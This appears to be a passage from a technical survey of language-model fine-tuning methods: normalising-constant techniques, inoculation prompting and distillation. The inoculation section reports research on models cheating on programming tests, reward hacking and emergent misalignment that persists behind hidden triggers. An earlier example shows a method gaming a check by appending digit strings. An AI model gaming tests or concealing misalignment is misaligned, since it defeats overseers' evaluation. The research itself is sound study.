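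The team tested the method on small models with 5,000 training prompts per task. In one task, a translation model had to write numbers as digits in French, so that "two" became "2" instead of "deux". The share of acceptable translations rose from 0.6% to about 70%, with almost no loss of translation quality. REINFORCE also satisfied the check, but by adding strings of digits to the end of each translation. The KL-penalised method of Ziegler and colleagues stayed too close to the original model to improve.

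Korbak and colleagues also tried using one constant for all prompts. This did much worse than conditional DPG on translation. The summarisation task required each summary to name at least four people, places or organisations, all of which had to appear in the article. With a single constant, the model's divergence from the targets on this task began to rise again after about 500 rounds. On a third task, writing Python functions that compile, the single constant did almost as well as conditional DPG, which raised the share of valid functions from about 40% to 65%. Z(x) varied less between prompts on this task, so a constant approximated it better.

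### Learning Z(x) with a network

Another approach uses the same rearranged formula for the tilted target as DPO, but keeps Z(x) in it. A policy equal to the target satisfies

log Z(x) + log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − r(x, y)/β = 0

for every response. The trajectory-balance loss is the square of the left-hand side, which is called the residual. It comes from research on generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, which learn to build objects step by step with probabilities proportional to a reward.

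In the four-response example with β = 1, log Z is 0.471. Before training, the log-ratio is zero, so the residual is −0.529 for the acceptable answers B and C and 0.471 for A and D. Gradient descent raises the probability of answers with negative residuals and lowers that of the others. At the target, B's log-ratio is 0.529 and its residual is zero.

*FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) applied this loss to mathematics and programming. Z(x) is unknown, so FlowRL trains a small three-layer network, from random weights and alongside the policy, to predict its logarithm from the language model's internal representation of the prompt. FlowRL also divides log-probabilities by response length and uses clipped importance weights for samples from a slightly older policy. Without the importance weights, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks fell from 35.6% to 26.7%.

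FlowRL standardises rewards within each group of eight responses, as GRPO does, so the strength of the tilt in its target depends on which responses it samples. The gap in standardised reward between a right and a wrong answer is 3.0 if one of the eight is right and 2.0 if four are.

The policy may not need an accurate Z(x) here. The gradient of the loss is twice the residual multiplied by ∇log π_θ(y|x). If the responses come from the current policy, any term in the residual that depends only on the prompt contributes zero to the gradient on average, as a baseline does. An error in log Z(x) then adds noise but does not change the average update. This is only approximately true because of the division by length and the use of samples from older policies.

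Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GFlowRL*, tested how much the network contributes by replacing its output with random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1. Average accuracy was 36.19% with the random numbers and 35.61% with the learned network, so the averages give no sign that the network learned anything useful. The differences were larger on individual benchmarks. The random version scored eight points higher on AMC 2023, a school competition, and five points lower on Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions.

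The network also appears to destabilise training. Liu and colleagues examined a public log of a FlowRL run and found that the size of the gradient exceeded one million in 55 of 421 steps. Its median was about 1,100, while the average for GRPO was 0.24. They attribute this to the network having to learn a complicated function from scratch in a few hundred steps, whereas the policy starts from a well-trained model and needs only small changes.

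### Estimating Z(x) from the rollouts

GFlowRL removes the network. For each prompt, it takes the group of rollouts that GRPO would also need and averages

r(x, y)/β + log π_ref(y|x) − log π_old(y|x)

where π_old is the policy that produced them. If the policy already equals the target, this quantity is exactly log Z(x) for every response. Before that, its average is too low by KL(π_old, p*). In the four-response example, the average is 0.35 at the start, while log Z is 0.471.

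The underestimate does little harm. The average in the formula is the group's mean penalised reward divided by β, so subtracting it works like the group baseline in GRPO. With fresh samples, no division by length and no clipping, the expected update has the same direction as in ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. GFlowRL's advantage over GRPO therefore can't come simply from matching a distribution, because maximising a KL-penalised reward has the same target.

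Part of the advantage comes from clipping, in which GFlowRL limits how far each response's residual can lie from zero. Removing the limits lowered average accuracy from 40.9% to 37.0%. The limit is wider for positive residuals than for negative ones, which Liu and colleagues say leaves more room to raise the probability of correct answers that the policy rarely gives. But in their formula such answers have negative residuals, so the tighter limit applies to them.

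The table shows results for models with 7 billion parameters. The mathematics column averages six benchmarks. LiveCodeBench and HumanEval+ are programming tests scored in per cent, and the Codeforces column gives ratings on that competitive programming site's scale.

| Method | Mathematics | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 23.0 | 30.7 | 887 | 80.9 |
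| PPO | 32.0 | 35.1 | 1403 | 82.3 |
| GRPO | 32.5 | 32.8 | 1314 | 80.1 |
| FlowRL | 35.6 | 37.4 | 1549 | 83.3 |
| GFlowRL | 40.9 | 38.6 | 1646 | 84.9 |

The scores for the first four rows are identical in the two papers, so Liu and colleagues probably reused the earlier results. FlowRL's lead also varies by benchmark, and on AMC 2023 it scored 54.5%, ten points below GRPO. For a 32-billion-parameter model, Zhu and colleagues report average mathematics scores of 48.4% for FlowRL, 43.3% for PPO and 38.3% for GRPO.

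Liu and colleagues also trained two mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. FlowRL did not converge on either. GFlowRL raised the mathematics average of the 30-billion-parameter model from 74.5% to 78.3%, compared with 75.8% for GRPO. It raised the average of the 235-billion-parameter model from 81.3% to 83.4% in 30 steps, while GRPO reached 82.4% in 100. These gains over GRPO are smaller than for the 7-billion-parameter model, which started from a much lower score.

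### Making Z(x) exact with quantiles

An error in Z(x) is more serious when the answers come from a fixed dataset, because it averages out only when the policy produces the samples. If the estimate of log Z(x) is too high by 1, a policy that fits perfectly makes every answer in the data 2.7 times less probable than it should be.

Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's responses. It is hard to estimate by sampling because rare responses with very high rewards dominate the average. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) calculates that when β = 0.1 and rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, a usable estimate would require about 10⁴⁰ samples.

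Their method, QRPO, changes the reward so that Z(x) has a known value. The new reward is the share of the reference model's responses that score no higher than the given one:

r_q(x, y) = P(r(x, y′) ≤ r(x, y)), with y′ drawn from π_ref(·|x)

A response at the median gets 0.5, and one that beats 90% of reference responses gets 0.9. If the original reward is continuous, then a tenth of the reference responses have a new reward below 0.1, half have one below 0.5, and a share t have one below t. The new reward is thus spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every prompt, and the average becomes a simple integral:

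Z = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β(exp(1/β) − 1)

The result no longer depends on the prompt. QRPO puts it into a squared loss,

(r_q(x, y) − β log Z − β log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)))²

which is the trajectory-balance loss multiplied by β². It needs only one answer at a time, and the answer can come from any source.

With β = 0.1, Z is about 2,203. The target makes the very best answers ten times as probable as they are under the reference model, and median answers about one-fifteenth as probable. An answer gains probability only if it beats 77% of the reference responses. Each answer in the data has a definite target probability, so the loss does not reward lowering the probabilities of good and bad answers together, as DPO's loss can.

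QRPO makes the constant exact by changing the original target. It uses only the answers' ranks, not how much better one answer is than another, much like best-of-n sampling. Matrenok and colleagues describe its target as close to best-of-n with n = 1/β + 1, which is 11 for β = 0.1.

The formula also fails for pass-or-fail rewards. In the four-response example, A and D have a quantile reward of 0.65, and B and C have 1. At β = 1, the true constant is 0.65e^0.65 + 0.35e = 2.20, but the formula gives 1.72. For rewards with few possible values, Matrenok and colleagues provide a separate version that estimates Z(x) directly from samples.

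The quantile still has to be estimated, and the experiments used 1 to 20 reference responses per prompt to do this. More responses helped when the training answers came from the reference model. One to three were enough when the answers came from a stronger model, probably because most of those answers were better than nearly everything the reference model would write.

The team compared QRPO with DPO, SimPO and REBEL, which fits the difference between two log-ratios to the difference between two rewards. They trained 225 models with each method. The first four columns show length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for two models, each trained separately on two datasets. The last column shows the share of tests that the Llama model passed on LeetCode programming problems.

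| Method | Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | LeetCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 18.1 | 18.1 | 27.6 | 27.2 | 20.9 |
| DPO | 47.7 | 39.4 | 42.1 | 38.8 | 30.2 |
| SimPO | 49.2 | 47.0 | 44.0 | 38.8 | 22.3 |
| REBEL | 46.3 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 31.5 | 26.1 |
| QRPO | 50.6 | 49.8 | 44.4 | 38.8 | 32.7 |

QRPO is best or tied for best in every column, but its margins over the next method are small. The tests do not include GRPO or other methods that sample during training.

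### Prompts that state the wanted property

A developer can avoid the normalising constant Z(x) by putting the goal into the prompt. In conditional training, a program scores each response in a dataset and adds a control token to the input, such as a marker for good or bad responses. The model then learns from all the responses by ordinary supervised fine-tuning. When using the trained model, the developer always includes the marker for good responses in the prompt.

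If the data comes from the reference model, Bayes' rule gives the distribution that the model learns for the good marker:

p(y|x, good) = π_ref(y|x) P(good|x, y) / P(good|x)

The denominator serves as Z(x), but no one has to compute it because the softmax normalises the model's output. In the four-response example, the model with the good marker would answer B 71% of the time and C 29%, which is the filtered target. With the bad marker, it would answer A 92% of the time and D 8%. The drawback is that the data contain few good responses to hard prompts for the model to learn from. The marker must also stay in the prompt, unless further training moves its effect into the weights.

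*BRAIn* (Pandey, Nandwani and colleagues, 2024) traces this idea to work from 2017 that trained special input vectors for features of style. Later methods used a token for "goodness" or marked a response as good if a reward model's score passed a threshold. BRAIn keeps the formula but, instead of using a marker, treats the distribution of good responses as a target and trains an ordinary policy to match it. If P(good|x, y) is proportional to exp(r/β), as the Bradley–Terry model suggests, this distribution is the tilted target.

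For each prompt, BRAIn draws 32 responses from a sampling model q and calculates two sets of weights:

uᵢ = π_ref(yᵢ|x) exp(r(x, yᵢ)/β) / q(yᵢ|x)

vᵢ = π_θ(yᵢ|x) / q(yᵢ|x)

The method divides each uᵢ by the sum of the u values and each vᵢ by the sum of the v values, so that both sets add up to one. It then multiplies the gradient of log π_θ(yᵢ|x) by the difference, uᵢ/Σu − vᵢ/Σv. Z(x) would appear in every uᵢ, so it cancels. For example, suppose q and the policy still equal the reference model, β = 1, and a group contains A twice, B once and C once. The normalised u values are 0.13 for each A and 0.37 for B and C, and the normalised v values are all 0.25. The multipliers are therefore −0.12 for each A and 0.12 for B and C.

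Subtracting the second set of shares is essential. The trained model's summaries of Reddit posts had a higher reward than the human-written ones in 95.2% of cases with the subtraction and 61.1% without it. The older DPG baseline, which Pandey and colleagues did not normalise by the group, reached 61.4%.

The BRAIn loss becomes the DPO loss if the group has only two responses, both from the reference model, and the better one gets all of the target weight. Pandey and colleagues removed these restrictions one at a time on a dialogue dataset, using a separate language model, Mixtral, as the judge. DPO on samples from the starting model won 66.8% of comparisons with the dataset's preferred answers. Sharing the weight between the two responses in proportion to exp(r/β) raised this to 69.3%. Comparing all 32 responses at once then raised it to 73.9%, which was most of the total improvement, and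 updating the sampling model during training raised it to 74.4%.

### Asking for bad behaviour during training

Control tokens require labels that separate good responses from bad ones. Inoculation prompting is for when the whole dataset shows an unwanted behaviour alongside a useful one. The developer keeps the responses unchanged but adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts. When the model is later used without that request, it shows the behaviour less than if it had been trained on the original prompts.

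Training raises the probability of the responses given the altered prompt. It affects ordinary prompts only because the model uses the same weights for both. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) suggests that requesting the behaviour in the prompt makes it less surprising, which leaves less pressure to change the model in general. Suppose a model cheats on a programming task 1% of the time normally and 90% of the time on request. A training example of cheating has a loss of 4.6 without the request and 0.1 with it. With one logit per behaviour, the gradient pushing up the cheating logit would be 0.99 without the request and 0.10 with it.

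Tan and colleagues showed the effect by training GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on answers to school mathematics problems that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When they trained it with a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) stating that the model always speaks Spanish, the trained model almost never used Spanish on other questions once the instruction was removed, but it still often wrote in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model learned to use Spanish but not capitals. In another test, half of the answers were in Spanish and half in French, and adding the Spanish instruction to the Spanish half produced a model that reliably answered in French.

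The same team applied the method to emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced these answers for three datasets, and the models still learned the narrow task.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, tested the method on four kinds of unwanted behaviour. In the first test, they trained Qwen-2-7B on programming solutions that all cheated by returning the value needed to pass the visible test. They tried four training prompts that requested cheating, and with two of them the trained model wrote more correct solutions than the starting model, although it had seen no correct ones in training. Unrelated instructions worked much worse, so the difference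 between training and test prompts does not alone explain the result. The method also reduced reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, agreement with users' wrong answers in mathematics, and toxicity in replies to Reddit posts.

A request generally worked better if it produced more of the bad behaviour before training. The correlation was 0.90 for restaurant reviews, 0.69 for toxicity and 0.57 for both agreement and a cheating experiment with another model, Mixtral. But none of the requests made Qwen-2-7B cheat before training, and they still worked as inoculation. Less surprise may therefore be only part of the explanation, although a request could make cheating more likely without making it common enough to appear in samples.

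Small changes in wording can alter how well an instruction works. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced agreement with wrong answers, but it was much less effective when "Respond" replaced "Behave". Safety training can also interfere with a prompt's effect. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that requests for harmful advice often failed to produce any, possibly because the models refused. Of the ten rewordings it tested, an instruction to play a villainous adviser worked best.

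Both 2025 papers covered only supervised fine-tuning. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) extends the evidence to reinforcement learning, with four or five runs per condition. Models that learned to exploit the reward became more misaligned in general, and inoculation prompting reduced this misalignment. Researchers also trained models on synthetic documents meant to instil a belief that would have the same protective effect. This training did not reduce the misalignment, even though tests suggested that the models had adopted the belief.

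The unwanted behaviour remains in the model. Wichers and colleagues found that two of six inoculated models followed requests for the bad behaviour more readily than models trained without inoculation. Tan and colleagues brought back misaligned answers with a short system prompt about writing code, which had not appeared in training. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide misalignment behind such triggers, so a test with ordinary prompts may miss it. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found the same weakness in a variant that uses an invented word as the cue. Even prompts that negated the cue often set off the bad behaviour.

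*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes a stratified form of the method to narrow these triggers. It compares this form with plain inoculation in six set-ups, each with six kinds of prompt that did not ask for the unwanted trait, including unrelated prompts and prompts that negated the request. The trait appeared less under the stratified form in all 36 comparisons, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 33 of them.

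## Matching a teacher model

Knowledge distillation trains one language model, the student, to match the distribution of another, the teacher (π_T). The developer does not have to estimate a normalising constant, because the teacher's probabilities already add up to one for every prompt. The teacher is often larger than the student, but it can also be an earlier version of the student, or the student itself with extra text in its prompt.

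### Two objectives

In the older method, the teacher writes answers and the developer fine-tunes the student on them. This minimises the forward KL,

KL(π_T, π_θ) = E_T[log π_T(y|x) − log π_θ(y|x)]

where E_T is the average over the teacher's answers. If the teacher's full next-token probabilities are available, the student can also learn to match all of them at each position, instead of only the tokens that the teacher happened to sample.

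On-policy distillation minimises the reverse KL,

KL(π_θ, π_T) = E_θ[log π_θ(y|x) − log π_T(y|x)]

where E_θ is the average over the student's answers. The student writes the text and the teacher only scores it. This is the familiar KL penalty with the reward set to zero and the teacher in place of the reference model. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a report from October 2025 that made the method widely known, notes that a program for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty may need only one changed line.

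The two methods have the same target, but they differ in which model writes the training text and in how noisy the updates are.

### One on-policy step

A training step works as follows:

1. The student answers a batch of prompts, and the program records the log-probability of each token.
2. The teacher processes each answer in a single pass, which gives the log-probability it would have assigned to each of the same tokens.
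3. For each token, the program subtracts the student's log-probability from the teacher's. The difference is the token's advantage.
4. The program multiplies the gradient of each token's log-probability by its advantage and updates the student.

Suppose the student assigned the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, and the teacher assigns them 0.6, 0.01 and 0.9. The advantages are 0.18, −3.00 and 0. The update makes the second token much less probable and leaves the third alone. If the answer were instead given a single reward for being wrong, GRPO would give all three tokens the same negative advantage.

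Thinking Machines Lab gives a real example in which the student model answers a puzzle about ice cubes in a hot frying pan. The student treated the puzzle as arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The tokens that began the misguided phrases received the largest penalties. The wrong final answer received almost no penalty because it was predictable from the text before it.

Step 3 is a simplification because it ignores how a token affects which prefixes come later. The exact gradient of the reverse KL multiplies each token's gradient by the sum of its own difference and those of all later tokens. In the example, the first token's multiplier would be −2.81 instead of 0.18. Thinking Machines Lab found that counting later tokens did not improve results and left them out.

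### Unfamiliar prefixes

A student that learns from the teacher's text sees only prefixes that the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue its own. If about one in 1,000 of its tokens is one the teacher would never write, about 63% of its 1,000-token answers contain at least one such mistake. The rest of each of those answers continues from a kind of text that was absent from training, which makes further mistakes more likely.

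On-policy distillation removes this mismatch, because the student trains on the prefixes it produces. But it introduces another, because the teacher now has to give probabilities for continuing text it would not have written. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) cut long student answers at different points and had the teacher finish them. The teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points above the student's after a prefix of 1,000 tokens, but only 2 points above after 16,000. Some of this decline is unavoidable, because a long prefix may already have committed the answer to a wrong approach.

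Of six limits on answer length tested in training, 3,000 and 7,000 tokens worked best. With limits of 10,000 or 15,000 tokens, training became unstable late in the run. In the 15,000-token run, the student's next-token choices first became erratic at the ends of answers, and the problem then spread towards the beginning.

### Costs and scores

Thinking Machines Lab first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model from Alibaba, on 400,000 problems with answers from a stronger model. The fine-tuned model scored 60% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 school competition problems. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised the score to 70%. The lab estimated from the trend in its supervised runs that supervised training would need about two million problems to reach the same score.

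On-policy distillation used about 1.7 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, including the teacher's. The extra supervised training would take about nine times as many if the teacher's answers already existed, and about 30 times as many if the teacher had to generate them. Both ratios depend on the extrapolated trend.

The lab also quotes the Qwen team's results on the same test. Starting from 55.0%, reinforcement learning reached 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours.

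These comparisons leave out the computation used to produce the teacher. In another experiment, the lab trained Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then distilled the result back into the original model. The student reached the teacher's level in fewer than ten steps and with 50 to 100 times less computation, partly because distillation also works with shorter answers and smaller batches. But the lab had to run the reinforcement learning first. Most of the computation in reinforcement learning goes into finding a good strategy, which distillation only has to copy.

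Distillation can also restore skills lost in fine-tuning. The lab fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, which had already been trained as an assistant, on a mix of 70% internal company documents and 30% chat data. Its score on questions about the company rose from 18% to 36%, but its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. The lab then used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher on general chat prompts. Instruction following recovered to 83%, and the score on company questions rose further, to 41%.

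### Noise near the teacher and far from it

When the student already matches the teacher, the correct update is zero. On-policy distillation gives this update on every sample, because the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities is log 1 = 0. Huang and colleagues prove that supervised training on sampled teacher answers gives a zero update only on average. For example, if a prompt has two answers with probability 0.5 each, a sample of the first answer pushes that answer's logit up by 0.5, and a sample of the second pushes it down by 0.5. A batch of four samples splits unevenly 62.5% of the time, and each uneven batch moves the student away from the teacher.

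This noise comes from sampling, not from the forward KL. If the student learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities, its update would also be zero.

The same noise may explain why Qwen3-32B got worse at following instructions when Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned it on the model's own answers. Such training should change nothing on average, but the decline occurred at every practical learning rate.

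The order can reverse when the two models are far apart. Suppose the student gives each of two answers half the time, but the teacher gives the first only once in a million. The log-ratios are −13.1 and 0.69. An on-policy sample changes the first answer's logit by −6.6 if the student gives the first answer and by −0.35 if it gives the second. A supervised sample is almost always the second answer, which changes that logit by −0.5. Huang and colleagues prove that as the teacher's probability for such an answer approaches zero, the variance of the on-policy update grows without limit, while the variance of the supervised update stays bounded.

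Their experiments fit this pattern. The table gives average scores on three mathematics tests. The first three teachers are copies of the student after 50, 100 or 200 steps of GRPO.

| Student | Teacher | Student before | Teacher | Supervised | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | GRPO, 50 steps | 8.1 | 13.0 | 16.8 | 17.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | GRPO, 100 steps | 8.1 | 17.8 | 19.8 | 20.8 |
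| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | GRPO, 200 steps | 8.1 | 23.8 | 26.1 | 26.6 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | JustRL-1.5B | 53.6 | 72.3 | 72.9 | 72.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | JustRL-1.5B | 15.3 | 72.3 | 47.5 | 3.2 |

On-policy distillation scores slightly higher with the nearby teachers but ruins the student in the last row. Each result comes from a single run, so the small differences could be due to chance. In the first three rows, both students outscore their teachers, so the scores reflect more than how closely the student matched the teacher.

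### When a better teacher does not help

JustRL-1.5B is R1-Distill-1.5B after further reinforcement learning, which helps explain why distillation between them works. When Li and colleagues distilled JustRL-1.5B into R1-Distill-1.5B, the student closed more than 80% of the gap to its teacher. They then replaced the teacher with R1-Distill-7B, a larger model that scores slightly higher than JustRL-1.5B, and the student did not improve at all. They argue that the 7B model learned from the same data as the student, so the student has little new to learn from it.

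A reverse experiment used JustRL-1.5B as the student. When the teacher was the student's own earlier version, the student lost everything it had gained from reinforcement learning. Training with the 7B teacher lowered the student's score to about the same level, even though that teacher scored higher than the student had at the start. If the student had matched the 7B teacher perfectly, it would have had the same score, so it must have been far from a perfect match when training ended.

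The student and teacher must also reason in a similar style. Li and colleagues measured this by the overlap between the two models' most probable next tokens. The overlap rose from 72% to 91% in a successful run and stayed flat in a failed one. Training on only the shared tokens worked almost as well as training on all of the student's most probable tokens.

The failed teacher's scores for whole answers still ranked a correct answer above a wrong one about 75% of the time, compared with 73% for the successful teacher. Li and colleagues suspect that the updates from different tokens partly cancelled each other out, but they did not test this.

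Supervised training before the on-policy stage did help. With Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the student and Qwen3-4B as the teacher, fine-tuning on 200,000 teacher answers made the later on-policy training more stable and improved its final result. The comparison is not quite even, because this student also saw more data. But the order makes sense, because the forward KL can teach the student tokens that it would almost never sample, and on-policy training can then correct how it uses them.

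### Combining specialists in open models

Several developers of open models now train separate specialists and then distil them into one model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how DeepSeek replaced a stage of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks with on-policy distillation from more than ten teachers. DeepSeek fine-tuned each teacher separately and trained it with GRPO in a field such as mathematics or programming. The distillation loss is a weighted sum of reverse KL divergences, one per teacher.

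DeepSeek compares the student's and teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary at each position, because using only the sampled token made the gradients noisy and often destabilised training. Storing about 128,000 numbers per token for every teacher would take too much memory. DeepSeek therefore stores the output of the teacher's last layer, which has 7,168 numbers per token in the larger DeepSeek-V4 model, and recomputes the probabilities from it when needed.

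Using only the sampled token takes less computation and can be enough. Li and colleagues found that it worked about as well as comparing the 4 to 64 most probable tokens. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) also reports stable training with sampled tokens only. Its two teachers came from the same fine-tuned model as the student, and a short supervised stage brought the student closer to them before distillation began. Based on Huang and colleagues' analysis, we would expect little noise in such a case.

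*GLM-5* (2026) uses distillation to recover skills that the model learned in early stages of reinforcement learning and partly lost in later ones. A final stage uses the checkpoints from those stages as teachers, on prompts from their own training sets. The advantage comes from the teacher, so training needs only one answer per prompt instead of a group. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists similar uses in Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2.

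DeepSeek says it chose distillation because mixed reinforcement learning and merging the specialists' weights often degrade performance. However, *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that a merged model kept most of its specialists' gains and beat the specialists on some tests.

A student can also match its teachers on the training tasks but lose ability on other tasks. In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B students on mathematics. The students reached 96% to 103% of their teachers' scores on tests similar to the training tasks, but on harder competition problems they scored 2% to 16% below the model they had started from. When the teachers were specialists trained with reinforcement learning, the students lost an average of 8.6 points on the harder problems and the teachers lost 11.4, so distillation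 reduced the forgetting.

Wang and colleagues counted a test as similar to the training tasks only if all three specialists kept more than 97% of the original model's score on it. Some of the loss on the other tests therefore follows from this definition. The classification did not use Qwen3-32B, which did better than the original model on most of the tests, but its students still lost 3 points on the harder problems. Combining a stronger teacher with broader training data removed the loss.

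### The same model with a longer prompt

In context distillation, the teacher is a copy of the student that sees additional text c, such as an instruction:

π_T(y|x) = π_ref(y|c, x)

The student receives only x. If training succeeds, it behaves without the instruction as the original model did with it. The developer no longer has to process c with every request or keep a control token in the prompt, but users can no longer switch the behaviour off by deleting the instruction.

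Training can also transfer side effects of the instruction. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned each model on 800 of its own solutions, written under an instruction not to express doubt. All the training solutions were correct, but accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 16.7% to 3.3% for Qwen3-8B-Base and from 13.3% to 6.7% for Qwen2.5-7B. The test has only 30 problems, so these drops amount to four problems and two problems.

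On-policy self-distillation gives the teacher a worked solution instead of an instruction. The student attempts the problem without the solution, and the teacher supplies next-token probabilities for each prefix of the attempt. With q for the teacher's probabilities and p for the student's, *Self-Supervised On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) gives the loss at each prefix as

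Σ_a min(q(a) log(q(a)/p(a)), 0.05)

where a runs over the vocabulary and the cap limits the contribution of any one token. This is a forward KL on the student's own text, so the direction of the divergence and the source of the text are separate choices.

Self-distillation can give a model feedback on every token without a stronger teacher. But the teacher has access to the answer, so its probabilities may not suit a student that doesn't. For example, if the student writes "Wait" with probability 0.10 before checking a step, and the teacher assigns it 0.01, training discourages a check that the student still needs. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) found that self-distillation can suppress such expressions of uncertainty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information* (2026) cites several studies in which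 self-distillation damaged long reasoning.

It is also unclear how much the solution contributes. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (Qiu and Agarwal, 2026) tested this with Qwen3 models of three sizes. On problems that a model had failed in all 12 earlier attempts, the teacher's success rate rose from 0–3% without the solution to 41–64% with it. But even with the solution, the teacher recognised only 13–26% of the student's faulty partial answers that it judged.

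Qwen3 models can write a separate block of reasoning before they answer, and developers can turn this mode on or off. The largest lasting gains came when the teacher had the mode on and the student had it off. In that setup, students did better when the teacher saw only the problem than when it also saw the solution. The difference was 1.4 points for the smallest model, which could be chance, 15.2 for the middle one and 8.6 for the largest. When teacher and student used the same mode, self-distillation gave no lasting improvement. Qiu and Agarwal conclude that the student was mostly learning to match, without a reasoning block, what the same model could already do with one.

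## The log-probability of a long output

Distillation can compare two models one token at a time, but most of the other methods use the log-probability of a whole response. A response of 2,000 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.3 per token has a total log-probability of −600, or a probability of about 10⁻²⁶¹. Such a response is ordinary, since its typical token has a probability of 0.74. The whole response is improbable only because so many others are possible.

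The common 32-bit number format turns anything below about 10⁻⁴⁵ into zero, so programs work with logarithms throughout. The 16-bit format in which many models run can only represent numbers near −600 in steps of 4, so adding another token's log-probability of −0.3 to the total would change nothing. Programs therefore usually add up the terms in 32 bits, where the steps are about 0.00006.

Small shifts in log-probability also add up over a long response when they are all in the same direction. If every token's log-probability rises by 0.001, a 5,000-token response becomes e⁵, or about 148, times as probable. Independent random errors largely cancel. With a standard deviation of 0.001 per token, they typically change the total by about 0.07, and the response's probability by about 7%. A small but consistent difference between two programs that run the same weights can therefore matter more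 than a larger random one.

### Scoring a finished response

Scoring takes one pass of the network over the prompt and the response together. The logits at each position apply to the next token, so the program uses the logits at the last prompt token to score the first response token. For each token it computes

log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) = zₜ − log Σ_v exp(z_v)

where zₜ is the logit of the token that actually came next and v runs over the vocabulary. It then adds up the results for the tokens that the policy chose. Besides the prompt, the mask removes the padding that makes all the sequences in a batch equally long and any text that a search engine or another tool inserted.

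The end token counts as part of the response. Suppose a model starts its answer with "Yes" 60% of the time and stops right after it in 10% of those cases. The complete answer "Yes" then has a probability of 0.06. A program that leaves out the end token computes 0.6, the probability of all answers that begin with "Yes", and training with that number does not directly affect when the model stops.

A rollout that reaches the length limit has no end token, so its log-probability covers only the beginning of an answer. The policy gradient can still use it, because the policy sampled those tokens. The program should not include an end token in the sum, since the policy never sampled one. Truncating preference pairs is riskier, because the labellers judged complete answers and the missing part may have decided their choice. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins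 for Direct Preference Optimization*, gave a pair zero weight if the prompt plus either answer exceeded 4,096 tokens. This excluded 354 of 36,299 pairs in their main dataset.

The logits take up a lot of memory. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a response of 5,000 tokens has 640 million logits, or 2.6 gigabytes in 32 bits, and their gradients take up as much again. Training only needs one log-probability per token, so a program can process 500 positions at a time, keep the 500 results and discard the logits. It then recalculates the logits for each group of positions when it computes the gradient. This takes some extra computation but gives the same result, apart from rounding.

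The program can also process the vocabulary in pieces. It keeps the largest logit so far, m, and the sum of exp(z − m) over the logits z it has seen. Suppose the first piece has logits 2 and 1. Then m is 2 and the sum is 1 + e⁻¹ = 1.37. If the second piece has logits 3 and 0, m rises to 3. The program multiplies the old sum by e⁻¹ to account for the new m, then adds 1 + e⁻³ for the new logits, which gives 1.55. The final value is 3 + log 1.55 = 3.44, the same as log(e² + e¹ + e³ + e⁰). Subtracting the largest logit also prevents the exponentials from becoming too large to represent.

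### Sums and averages

Every additional token lowers the total log-probability or leaves it unchanged, so long answers tend to have lower totals. Suppose answer A has 10 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.5, and answer B has 100 tokens with an average of −0.2. The totals are −5 and −20, so A is about 3.3 million times as probable as B, even though B's tokens were easier to predict on average.

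The choice matters even without training. Some multiple-choice tests treat the answer with the highest log-probability as the model's answer. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) warns that using the summed log-probability may often select the shortest answer. One remedy is to divide the sum by the number of tokens. Another is to divide it by the number of bytes, which does not depend on how a model splits text into tokens.

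*MARS* (2024) points out that when log-probabilities are averaged over tokens, exponentiating them no longer gives a probability distribution over responses. If a model has four possible responses of two tokens, each with probability 0.25, each gets a score of 0.5, and the scores add up to 2 rather than 1.

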